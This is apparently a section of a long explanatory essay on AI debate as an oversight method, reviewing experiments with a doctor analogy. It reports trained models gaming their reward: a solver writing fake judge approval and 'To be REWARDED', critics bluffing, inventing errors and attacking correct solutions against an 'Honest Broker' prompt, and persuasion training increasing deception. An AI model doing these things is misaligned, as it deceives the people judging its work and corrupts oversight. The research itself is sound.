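Serving everyone with the same weights can leave users uninformed even when the designers are real rivals. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users, each of whom picks one provider to consult. If providers can offer each user a separate conversation rule, a version of the earlier condition guarantees every user roughly what a perfectly aligned provider could give her using the information that all the providers share. If each provider has to offer everyone the same rule, as with an open-weight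 model that anyone can download, the same condition allows equilibria in which users learn essentially nothing. A provider may withhold a fact from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it. Even with separate rules, the guarantee covers only shared information, so it wouldn't extend to the doctor's report if only one company had it.

### A critic that is free to agree

A second model can help a judge even if it isn't assigned to oppose the first. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic running on the same model then read the solution and declared whether it agreed. The two gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic couldn't change its position during the debate, but it didn't have to attack a solution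 it thought was right. None of the models was trained to debate for the experiment.

The baseline was a judge who heard only the first model defending its own solution. The measure, macro-F1, averages the judge's separate scores for recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

| Task | Arguing model | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points |
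|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler judge prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The gains of 7 to 16 points came mostly from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, and its score came within three points of the critic's. The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole improvement, and full debates produced the same verdict as opening statements alone in 94–99% of cases. Replacing the critic with a second model that also defended a solution didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so the extra text did not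 explain the improvement.

This fits ordinary helpfulness better than it fits the argument from good play. The critic didn't need to want the solution rejected, or to argue as if it did. The judge gained because a more capable reader checked the work and reported what it found. When a critic is free to agree, its position is also informative in itself. If B's advocate must argue for B whatever it believes, the doctor can learn only from the evidence it presents. If it could have agreed with A's advocate and didn't, its disagreement is evidence too.

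The critic's disadvantage is that it can be fooled. Its mistakes were mostly agreeing with wrong solutions, especially on the puzzles, and an assigned opponent can't make that mistake. A critic that shares the first adviser's blind spots will endorse its errors, and the doctor might mistake the agreement of two copies for independent confirmation. The experiment also covered only five pairings and tasks with checkable answers, and the paper's explanation of when critics help is a hypothesis. The experiment measured how well judges labelled solutions, so it can't show what a model would learn from being rewarded with those labels.

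### Where good play stops

The argument from behaviour holds only where the advocate behaves as a player who wanted to win would. A developer can check this on cases like those in training. But in an equilibrium, an adviser's rule must be a best response for any evidence that might turn up, meaning that no other rule could do better against its opponents. Training compares only the alternatives that the model tried against copies of itself, so it establishes much less.

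Suppose that in 80% of the doctor's cases the damaging evidence is a published trial, as it was in training, and B's advocate always shows it. In the other 20% the evidence is unfamiliar, such as a table in a regulator's safety notice, and the advocate shows it only a quarter of the time. The overall disclosure rate is 0.85, and the doctor is right about 80.7% of the time, nearly as often as with a perfect opponent, so a developer looking only at these averages would be satisfied.

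The overall rate is also above 0.79, the threshold at which the advocate's silence justified skipping a referral to the specialist. When B's advocate is silent, the doctor becomes about 81% confident in A and skips the referral. But in the unfamiliar cases, where the habit doesn't apply, she should be only about 73% confident, and she should refer. If she can't tell which kind of case she has, she will rely on the overall rate and skip referrals she should make.

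A new opponent could cause the same trouble. Suppose the hospital replaces A's advocate with another company's model, which cites 30 favourable but minor studies in its opening statement. In self-play, B's advocate learned to answer every point in turn, because the copy it argued against never made more than four. It now answers all 30 and mentions the damaging trial only near the end, which the doctor may not reach. An advocate that wanted B to win would notice that the doctor was running out of time and put the trial first.

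In the discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a commenter distinguished game-playing programs that search directly for the highest-scoring moves from networks that have absorbed the results of earlier optimisation as rules of thumb. AlphaZero combines the two. Turner replied that it was still extremely good without its search, and that direct optimisation had not worked at scale in the past. This gives the good-play view some support, since a network's trained habits alone can evidently produce strong play. But a board game has the same rules and pieces every time, while the doctor's next patient may bring a kind of evidence that the model has never had to argue about.

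A language model that reasons before it answers can do something closer to search. It can reason about what this doctor believes, which evidence would change her mind, and whether the other adviser has already dealt with that evidence. A model that did this well for any reader, opponent and body of evidence would meet the theorems' requirements. But it would also have a wish to win, since a learned goal is a matter of how a model behaves across situations. The good-play view is right that the doctor doesn't need the model to have a further inner preference behind the behaviour, but it is wrong if it means that skill on familiar cases is enough, unless all her cases are familiar.

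In Buhl and colleagues' safety case, training continues during deployment, which would narrow this gap because the model would be scored on the cases it handles there. The doctor's advisers have fixed weights, so the hospital would have to test which kinds of cases they play well on.

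## What models trained on debate have learned so far

Researchers have trained models to win debates since 2023 and recorded how the models' arguments changed during training. Competing views of what goals the models learn predict different changes. If training produces a wish to win, or skilled play that has the same effect, debaters should get better at finding the evidence that matters and answering their opponents. If it produces persuasiveness, they should write more of whatever the judge will accept. None of the experiments tested what a model tries to bring about outside the debate, so their evidence about goals is indirect.

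### Debaters that learned to quote

In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained models to debate, but the judge didn't become significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success. Two debaters argued over multiple-choice questions about short stories, one assigned the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both. The judge, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, then picked an answer and stated its confidence. This setup resembles the doctor's situation more than the later experiments do, because the debaters have assigned sides and decide what the judge sees.

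Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to debate. It first imitated debates by people and by GPT-4, and then copies of it debated each other. At each turn the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from both. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debate. Training made the model more likely to write the speech with the higher reward. Because both speeches argued for the same answer, neither could get a higher reward just for being on the correct side.

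The model's estimated win rate against other saved versions of itself rose from 31% before self-play to 67% afterwards. These estimates use Elo scores from a tournament in which each pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides. The judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often when it heard two copies of the fully trained debater than when it heard two copies of the starting model, although training did not reward the debaters for the judge's accuracy.

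Arnesen and colleagues also trained a lone persuader, which argued for an assigned answer with no opponent. Its reward increased with the judge's confidence in that answer. Over training, the judge went from accepting its answer 36% of the time to 50%, but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debaters came to quote 96% more words in their speeches, while the lone persuader came to quote 70% fewer, though its trend was barely significant. Almost everything the persuader quoted in its second speech repeated the first.

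For the doctor, the increase in quotation is the most encouraging finding of the experiment. Each debater held evidence that the judge couldn't get any other way, and training led it to show more. This is what competitive revelation requires, and the lone persuader didn't learn it. However, the debaters' replies to each other seem to have mattered little, as a comparison of four formats shows:

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
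|---|---|
| One persuader's case for one answer | 68% |
| Two persuaders' opposite cases, scored separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two persuaders' opposite cases, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the top and bottom rows come from the judge hearing both sides, even though the persuaders had trained without opponents and never saw each other's speeches. Debates with one speech per side, which left no chance to reply, were as useful to the judge as debates with two.

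An advocate that wanted its side to win would quote more, but so would a model that had learned the habit because judges respond to quotations. The lack of useful replies is slight evidence against a wish to win, which would give an advocate reason to attack a weak case, but a model this small may just have been bad at refutation. In the drug example, B's advocate could cite the damaging report in its opening. Exposing a report that A's advocate had forged would require a reply, and these debaters showed little sign of having learned to reply effectively.

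### One model in both roles

Kenton and colleagues trained a much stronger model, roughly in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write solutions as Alice and critiques as Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which got about two thirds of the problems right when asked to solve them itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Debate training never used the known answers, so they could serve as an independent measure.

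For comparison, they trained Alice alone, with no one helping the judge score her solutions. In a separate run, they rewarded her directly for correct answers.

| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, reading only her solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the one-player baseline and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

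They consider what happened after the peak more important. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are no better than chance. If TP and TN count the right solutions accepted and the wrong ones rejected, and FP and FN count the wrong ones accepted and the right ones rejected, then:

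MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of Alice's 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Her reward, the share of solutions accepted, is 0.75, and the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.63. If Alice learns to get 69 right solutions and 25 wrong ones accepted, her reward rises to 0.94 but the MCC falls to 0.29. In the actual training runs, the baseline's MCC fell steadily, while under debate it stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

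The baseline transcripts suggest that Alice had learned to insert comments approving of her reasoning into her solutions, as if the judge or Bob had written them. She did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. One problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch for a secretary who always types the letter on top of the pile. Alice assumed that the ninth letter would always be typed next, overlooking that it might already be done or might arrive later, and answered 128 instead of 704. She then wrote lines in which an imagined judge and Bob agreed with her. The solution ended by repeating "To be REWARDED", and the real judge accepted it.

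This looks like the writing of a reward-seeker, but Alice may have been echoing her instructions, which said she needed exceptionally legible reasoning "to win the debate and be rewarded". Imagined approval also seems to have swayed this judge, which would have been enough for training to reinforce it, whatever the model was aiming at.

In the debate runs, Alice's solutions late in training didn't show these habits, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Either having an opponent made such tricks less rewarding, or she learned them more slowly. Debate training was slower overall because its learning rate was four times lower and only half of each batch trained her solutions. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which habits debate prevents.

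One worry in the 2018 proposal was that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. One experiment gave evidence on this by matching one debater, Alice, from one point in training against the other, Bob, from slightly earlier or later. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first quarter. After that, win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycles.

Competition for a verdict was not enough to produce these benefits. In a preliminary experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two of Alice's solutions and gave a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. This reward is zero-sum, like a debate's, but Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Neither solution contained any criticism of the other. A judge needs that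 criticism, and competition between two polished solutions may not produce it.

### When the reward contradicts the prompt

If an advocate is only an assistant playing a part, its opposition should depend on the prompt. Kenton and colleagues in effect tested this by giving Bob, who reviewed Alice's solution, two different instructions. In three of the four main debate runs, they called him an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and told him to confirm a correct solution and that misleading the judge would be a failure of his role. In the fourth, they asked him for the strongest possible evidence against Alice. If he found no error, he was to point the judge to the part of her solution most worth checking, without suggesting that she was right.

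Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right. Late in training he rarely did, and he attacked and nitpicked in the same way under both the attacking prompt and the Honest Broker prompt. The comparison rests on one run with the attacking prompt and a partly automated reading of transcripts, so it could have missed small differences. Still, training clearly produced behaviour that the Honest Broker prompt forbade.

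The reward easily explains one of Bob's late habits, quibbling about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. Quibbling occasionally won him some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Suppose the judge gives Alice all eight votes when Bob confirms her solution and seven when he quibbles. Bob loses the debate either way, but he earns 0.125 for quibbling and nothing for confirming, so every update favours quibbling.

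The result shows that training can instil opposition, so the doctor needn't rely on the prompt alone to get two advisers who disagree. It also counts against the simplest version of the role-play view, in which debate training does not change the assistant's conduct. But a wish to win is only one explanation of Bob's behaviour, since a habit of objecting would produce the same transcripts.

The result also casts some doubt on the more reassuring version of the role-play view. In Marks and colleagues' account, a model keeps a good character if its training prompts openly call for the behavior being rewarded. The Honest Broker prompt called for honesty, but training rewarded nitpicking correct solutions. By their reasoning, bad conduct should spread beyond the debate in this case. Kenton and colleagues didn't test for this, and they list the link between debate training and deception as future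 work.

The judge also loses information when Bob stops conceding. Suppose 70% of solutions are right, and early in training Bob objects to 95% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones. An objection should then lower the judge's confidence in the solution from 70% to about 42%, before the judge has checked anything. Once Bob objects to everything, the judge can learn only from the content of his objections.

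Kenton and colleagues then prompted Alice to be dishonest, telling her to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer and a subtle mistake hidden in it. At first she obeyed, often clumsily, and once openly wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. As training continued, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as under the ordinary prompt. This also happened when she trained without a critic, so Bob's opposition didn't cause the change. The researchers suggest that solving a problem is an easier way to convince the judge than disguising an error.

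The outcome for Bob was worse. The researchers told him to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion by defending Alice when she was wrong and inventing a fatal flaw when she was right. They tried this only with a weakened judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors and bluffing throughout training, and the judge's verdicts were worse than with an ordinary Bob. The reward always favored getting Alice rejected, so it agreed with the half of his instruction about attacking correct solutions. Because the judge couldn't catch him, nothing in training discouraged those attacks.

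Together, these results suggest that training preserves the behavior that earns more reward, and that it removed dishonesty where honesty earned more. Prompted dishonesty is also easier to unlearn than a dishonest disposition, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it is a relatively mild test.

### Critics that beat the judge by hacking it

Judge hacking means winning reward by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of being right, and critics have proved prone to it. In early runs without word limits, the critic, Bob, wrote much longer critiques and won on almost all problems, because the judge tended to side with whoever wrote more. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance, but at 150 words he began to use bold type and emphatic language, and he occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training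 unless developers restrict the players. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

What a critic learns also depends on how well the judge checks its attacks, as two transcripts from late in training with the normal judge illustrate. In one, Alice claimed a minimum value for an expression, and Bob pointed out that her value would require an equation to have three positive roots when it has only one real root. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed with Bob, and ruled against Alice. In the other, Alice correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and Bob accused her of contradicting herself over a special case. The judge worked through that too and rejected the accusation.

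With the weakened judge, Bob relied mostly on bluffs. He invented quotations, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and put his accusations in capital letters. His valid criticisms were almost all about copying errors. Adding a third turn, in which Alice could answer, made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and her accuracy was nearly as high as in debate with the normal judge. But her answers also became more aggressive, with capitals and accusations of her own. So a right to reply helps even when both sides argue badly. The doctor could apply this by asking A's advocate to respond to what B's advocate wrote.

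Kenton and colleagues contrast their work with another group's similar experiment, run at about the same time on smaller open-weight models. Copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B debated competition mathematics problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer of two formats, the proposer gave a solution, the critic commented, the proposer replied, and the critic had the last word. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during training, and it rose further with a critic than without one. But after about the first 50 training steps of the longer format, the judge's verdicts became far less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

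The critics learned to condemn every solution, good or bad, in harsh, emotive terms. In the longer format, they learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. A judge as strong as the debaters slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. These results come from a single random seed, though the researchers had seen similar patterns in other runs. They also put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic, and they capped each piece of writing at 768 tokens, or several hundred words. A critic with little room to reason may find fewer real errors, which would make harsh language relatively more rewarding.

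The proposer could improve while its judge deteriorated because the judge only had to accept correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution still earns 0.15 more on average than a wrong one, so training still favours being correct. But if 70% of solutions are correct, this judge is right only 42.5% of the time, while a judge who accepted everything would be right 70% of the time. That may not matter to a developer who plans to deploy only the proposer, but it would matter to the doctor, because she reads the arguments and is in the judge's position.

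A critic that agrees first and attacks later seems to want to win, because agreement leaves the proposer with nothing to rebut. But training credits a critic's whole performance with the final result, so it could have reinforced the agreeable opening just because that opening tended to occur in debates the critic won. The difference would matter to the doctor if B's advocate had this habit and she asked it for a single comment. An advocate following a fixed routine would open by agreeing that A looks better, and she might take that as confirmation. An advocate that wanted B prescribed would notice that there was no later turn and show her the report at once.

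### Whether a critic needs training to oppose

Much of the case for a learned wish to win assumes that self-play is where the opposition comes from. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used a critic whose weights stayed fixed while Alice trained, and found that it did no better than having no critic. They concluded that the two roles must train together. (Debates in which the judge could declare a draw did no better either, which fits the argument that friendlier scoring weakens the opposition.)

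Arcadia Alignment, a research group, published a nearly opposite result in 2026, using a method that doesn't change any weights. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model judged the combinations. The researchers then imitated the effect of training by best-of-N selection, which means drawing n answers at random from the pool and keeping the one that the judge scores highest. If k is an answer's rank among N, with the best answer ranked N, the chance that selection picks it is:

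(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With ten random draws from a pool of 50, the solution the judge scores highest has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for one draw. Selection works the same way for a critic, except that it keeps the critique that lowers the judge's score the most.

Arcadia Alignment's test covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of chosen solutions that were correct. Adding a critic reversed this. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant further difference. Arcadia Alignment concludes that a prompted critic was enough on most of the questions, but not that optimising critics is useless, because its samples were too small to detect modest gains.

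The critics in this experiment opposed the solutions because Arcadia Alignment told them that their only job was to argue that the solution was wrong, and that they must never concede. An assistant playing a role can evidently be a useful opponent without debate training. The experiment can't show what training would have added, because best-of-N selection doesn't change the model.

The two results are probably compatible. Choosing among ten or twenty solutions is a weak form of optimisation that gives a solver little time to discover what a fixed critic overlooks. Over a long training run, a solver could find and exploit the gaps in an unchanging critic, while a critic that trains alongside it has a chance to close them. If so, self-play is valuable mainly for keeping up with an opponent that is also learning. The doctor's advisers have stopped learning, so a well-prompted critic might serve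 her about as well as a trained one.

In a follow-up, a member of the group found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little in most settings. Similarly, the doctor might gain more from asking B's advocate the same question several times than from finding a more aggressive advocate.

Stronger critiques did help on some programming questions, usually when the critic found a specific input on which the program failed. One program used a guessed formula for the average length of a random walk. The judge was 59% confident in the program after a critique that found no counterexample, but its confidence fell to zero after another critique. In that one, the critic claimed that a walker starting in the middle of a line of three points takes 4 steps on average to visit them all, not the 6 that the formula gives.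 The formula is wrong there, but the correct value is 5. The judge had to answer with a single word and no reasoning, so it couldn't have checked the figure. The precise number persuaded the judge even though it was false, and in this case the judge happened to reach the right verdict.

Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues helps show whether trained critics attack correct solutions by mistake. They froze the solver, Alice, and trained two versions of the critic, Bob, with the true answers available. When they rewarded Bob for correctly classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the true verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or slow to change its verdict. The starting model could therefore learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. That makes it less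 likely that a debate-trained Bob's attacks on correct solutions were all mistakes, although the critic that learned to classify was trained differently from the one that attacked.

The slow progress in the second version points to a more general difficulty for debate. The 2018 proposal expressed the hope that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one. Here, models found it hard to learn to convince a weaker judge of the truth, even when they were rewarded for exactly that. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* likewise reports gains only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and a critic that knows the answer still has to convey it to the judge.

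### Learning to convince spreads more easily than learning to be right

If training favours a general goal over a collection of tricks, whatever works on every question should spread. Kenton and colleagues found something like this when they trained on only a fifth of their problems. A model rewarded for matching the true answers did much better on the problems it practised than on new ones, but the gap in reward was much smaller when a judge gave the reward and there was no critic. Their explanation is that the judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while the mathematical skills needed vary.

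This gives some support to Geoffrey Irving's expectation that strong learners acquire general procedures. But the procedure that generalised was getting a solution past one particular judge. In the baseline, it included writing approval in the judge's name, which requires no preference about the outcome and no evidence about the problem. *Wrong the Same Way* similarly found that shared weights accumulate whatever exploit works on many problems. Self-play adds an opponent who can expose such exploits, but the critics' own exploits, such as length and invented errors, survived wherever the judge failed to catch them.

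How much of this would affect a human reader depends on whether a critic has learned one judge's quirks or something more general about persuasion. When Arnesen and colleagues had an ordinary GPT-4o judge their models, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the training judge, compared with only 0.51 for the lone persuaders. Training against an opponent therefore seems to have taught skills that persuade more than one judge, which in that experiment included showing the evidence. Both judges came from the same company, though, and it is less clear what would happen with a doctor. Bold type may not sway her, but she has less time than a language model to check 50 lines of algebra or a table of trial results.

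## Whether opposition lasts after the training rewards stop

A model's weights stay fixed after training ends, so it will treat the same prompt the same way a year later, whereas a human advocate may lose interest in a case once the pay stops. If the doctor's advisers stop opposing each other, her conversation must differ from a training debate in some way that affects them. The format or the opponent may be new, or the conversation may contain signs that nobody is scoring the advisers.

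### Advocates with a fee at stake

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gave an influential economic reason for hiring opposed advocates. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model. A decision-maker chooses between A, B and the status quo, and wants someone to look for evidence on both sides first. She can't verify how hard anyone searches or what they find well enough to write it into a contract, so she has to pay according to the decision. This makes a single investigator hard to motivate, because if he finds evidence for both A and B, it cancels out and the decision stays at the status quo, just as if he had found nothing.

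Suppose each search takes 1 unit of effort and has a 30% chance of finding evidence, and that the status quo stays in place if evidence turns up on both sides. An investigator who gets a fee whenever the decision changes the status quo will earn it 30% of the time if he searches one side and 42% of the time if he searches both. Because the second search adds only 12 percentage points, the fee must be at least 8.33 to make it worthwhile. He then earns 3.5 on average for 2 units of effort. If the decision-maker instead hires two advocates and pays each one only when the decision goes his way, each wins 21% of the time and a fee of 4.76 is enough. Their combined expected pay is 2, which just covers their effort. If a search succeeds half the time or more, no such fee will make a single investigator search both sides.

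These advocates have no interest in A or B apart from the fee, and their effort follows the fee closely. Beniers and colleagues show that an advocate's effort can stop partway through a case. If A's advocate finds evidence early, B's advocate can at best bring the decision back to the status quo, and he stops searching if he gets nothing for that. The decision-maker can also pay him for that outcome, but then he sometimes gets paid without having worked. She can save money by hiring the advocates one after the other and setting the second one's fee after seeing what the first one found.

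The doctor's option of referring the patient to a specialist works like the status quo. Suppose B's advocate holds a weak report that would leave the doctor 60% confident in A. She would refer the patient, so an advocate that cares only about B being prescribed gains nothing by showing the report. A reward that rises with the judge's confidence, like the one Arnesen and colleagues used, gives credit for partial success, so it should teach a debater to show such evidence anyway.

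*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in this line of work, finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they are hired to argue opposing sides, because someone who already cares which side wins needs less pay. A debate-trained model that wanted to win would be the extreme case, since it would work without pay. If training left the model with no wish to win, the doctor would have no fee to offer it as a substitute.

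### Three ways to use the model after training

The hospital could use a debate-trained model in three ways. It could have the model advise alone, writing a proposal with no debate afterward, which the group that trained Qwen3 models to debate mathematics expects to be the typical use. It could run both advocates with the weights that debate training produced. Or it could run both advocates after the developer has trained the model further to be helpful, as developers usually do with commercial assistants.

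| What the model learned | It advises alone | Both advocates, weights unchanged | Both advocates, after helpfulness training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to win | Defends its answer and hides flaws that nobody else will expose | Keeps opposing | Keeps opposing where the later training didn't reach |
| Skilled play by habit | Keeps the care that its critics taught it | Keeps opposing on familiar kinds of evidence | Loses habits that users disliked |
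| Persuasiveness | Writes a polished case | Writes two polished cases | Writes two polished, friendlier cases |
| Judge-pleasing | Follows the doctor's leaning | Both advisers drift towards her leaning | Both drift further |
| An assistant playing a part | Gives its honest view | Argues for its side while she wants that | Much the same |
| Reward-seeking | Writes for whoever might be scoring | Opposes if a debate judge seems likely enough | Leans towards what users rate highly |

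Removing the opponent matters most when a model's learned goal is to win. Suppose that in training a false claim raises the proposer's chance of winning by 15 percentage points if the critic misses it and lowers it by 50 if the critic catches it, which happens 40% of the time. On average the claim lowers the chance of winning by 11 points, so training discourages it. Without a critic, the same claim raises the chance by 15 points. A proposer that learned honesty as a habit will stay honest, while one that works out each time what will win has a reason to lie. But it can act on that reason only if it can detect that the critic is gone. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained writes before its critic does, so with an identical prompt it couldn't detect whether a critique would follow.

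With both advocates in place, a reward-seeker may keep opposing its counterpart because it might still be scored. Suppose that showing the damaging report on A earns 0.6 from a debate judge, but loses 0.2 if the doctor is rating her satisfaction and dislikes contradiction. The model assigns a 1% chance to a debate judge scoring the conversation, a 2% chance to the doctor's rating counting, and a 97% chance to nothing being scored. Showing the report has an expected gain of 0.006 and an expected loss of 0.004, so the model shows it. The 97% doesn't affect the choice, because neither option earns anything when nothing is scored. But the net gain is only 0.002, so almost any other motive, such as a trained preference for short answers, could outweigh it.

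The effect of helpfulness training is harder to predict. It normally scores one response at a time, so a model that sides with its reader gains reward without losing any in an opposing role, as it would in self-play. The closest evidence is Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, in which a later reward overrode a trained character on the rewarded behaviour but left parts of it intact elsewhere. If opposition learned in debate behaves like that character, it would fade in ordinary consultations and survive in prompts that look like debates, and the doctor's conversation has features of both.

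### What carries over from competitive training

Skills learned in competition seem to carry over to tasks with no opponent. In one self-play project, language models played tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiating game against copies of themselves, with reported gains of up to 10% on eight reasoning benchmarks. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 26 more games, with program code deciding the winner. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, to imitate a larger model playing these games against itself, and then had the small model play against itself for reward.

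The model's average score on 13 benchmarks, covering mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial tasks, rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after imitation and to 64.9 after self-play. Self-play added only 2.4 of the 19.4 points. Imitating the same larger model on reasoning problems that weren't games raised the score to 60.8, so most of the gain didn't depend on games. The benchmark questions also have no opposing sides, so a model that had learned a goal of winning could score the same as one that had only learned to plan ahead.

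A closer parallel to the doctor's advisers is a model that plays two opposed roles. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained single models as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to make its purpose hard to recognise, and the defender answers it. The attacker gets a reward if the answer is harmful or if the defender refuses a harmless request, and the defender loses what the attacker gains. The total isn't strictly zero-sum, because both roles also get small rewards for correct formatting and the attacker gets one for keeping the request's original intent.

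Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the basic game, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe by the reward model's standard. The defender can always refuse and score zero, so its equilibrium score can't be below zero. The attacker already uses the prompts on which the defender scores worst, so no other prompt can push the score below zero. This guarantee covers prompts that never came up in training, but it holds only at the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues accept is hard to reach exactly.

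The training cut the success rate of attacks by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks in models that had already had ordinary safety training. It also produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The defender kept resisting attacks when no reward was at stake and its training partner was gone. The same weights had also practised eliciting harmful answers, apparently without becoming less safe in the defender's role. This is decent evidence that one model can switch between opposed behaviours depending on the prompt, as the doctor's advisers must. It is weaker evidence about goals, since recognising a disguised request could be a habit.

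Training on the game reward alone tended to make open-ended conversation worse. Liu and colleagues prevented this by mixing in training on answers distilled from the model itself. A developer who wanted advocates to be both opposed and helpful could try the same approach, training for both at once instead of adding helpfulness at the end.

The effects of competition can also remain in a prompt. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) kept a model's weights fixed and evolved the debaters' instructions, using questions from the same set of stories that Arnesen and colleagues used. In each generation they kept the better half of the prompts and had a model write variations on them. In one set of runs they selected prompts that won debates, and in another they selected pairs of prompts that helped the judge find the right answer. The prompts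 selected for winning had a gap between training and test accuracy that was up to 13.94% smaller than the gap for the pairs selected for helping the judge, and they did at least as well on the test questions.

A prompt stays in place after selection ends, so the hospital could directly supply the prompts that competition produced and know exactly what it had supplied. It would also need to read them, because in one run, prompts that relied on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but prompts that relied on deception overtook them in the last two.

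### Habits learned from winning an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when only the audience's choice counts. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write messages like those most of the simulated people preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages.

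They tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and had GPT-4o flag messages that misrepresented the facts. The results below are for text feedback.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
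| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Some of these changes are small. El and Zou report a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. That figure is for Llama's sales pitches and amounts to about three more flagged pitches in 1,024. They pair it with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The increase in false social media posts from Qwen is much larger, from about 17 posts to 49, while Llama's posts became more accurate.

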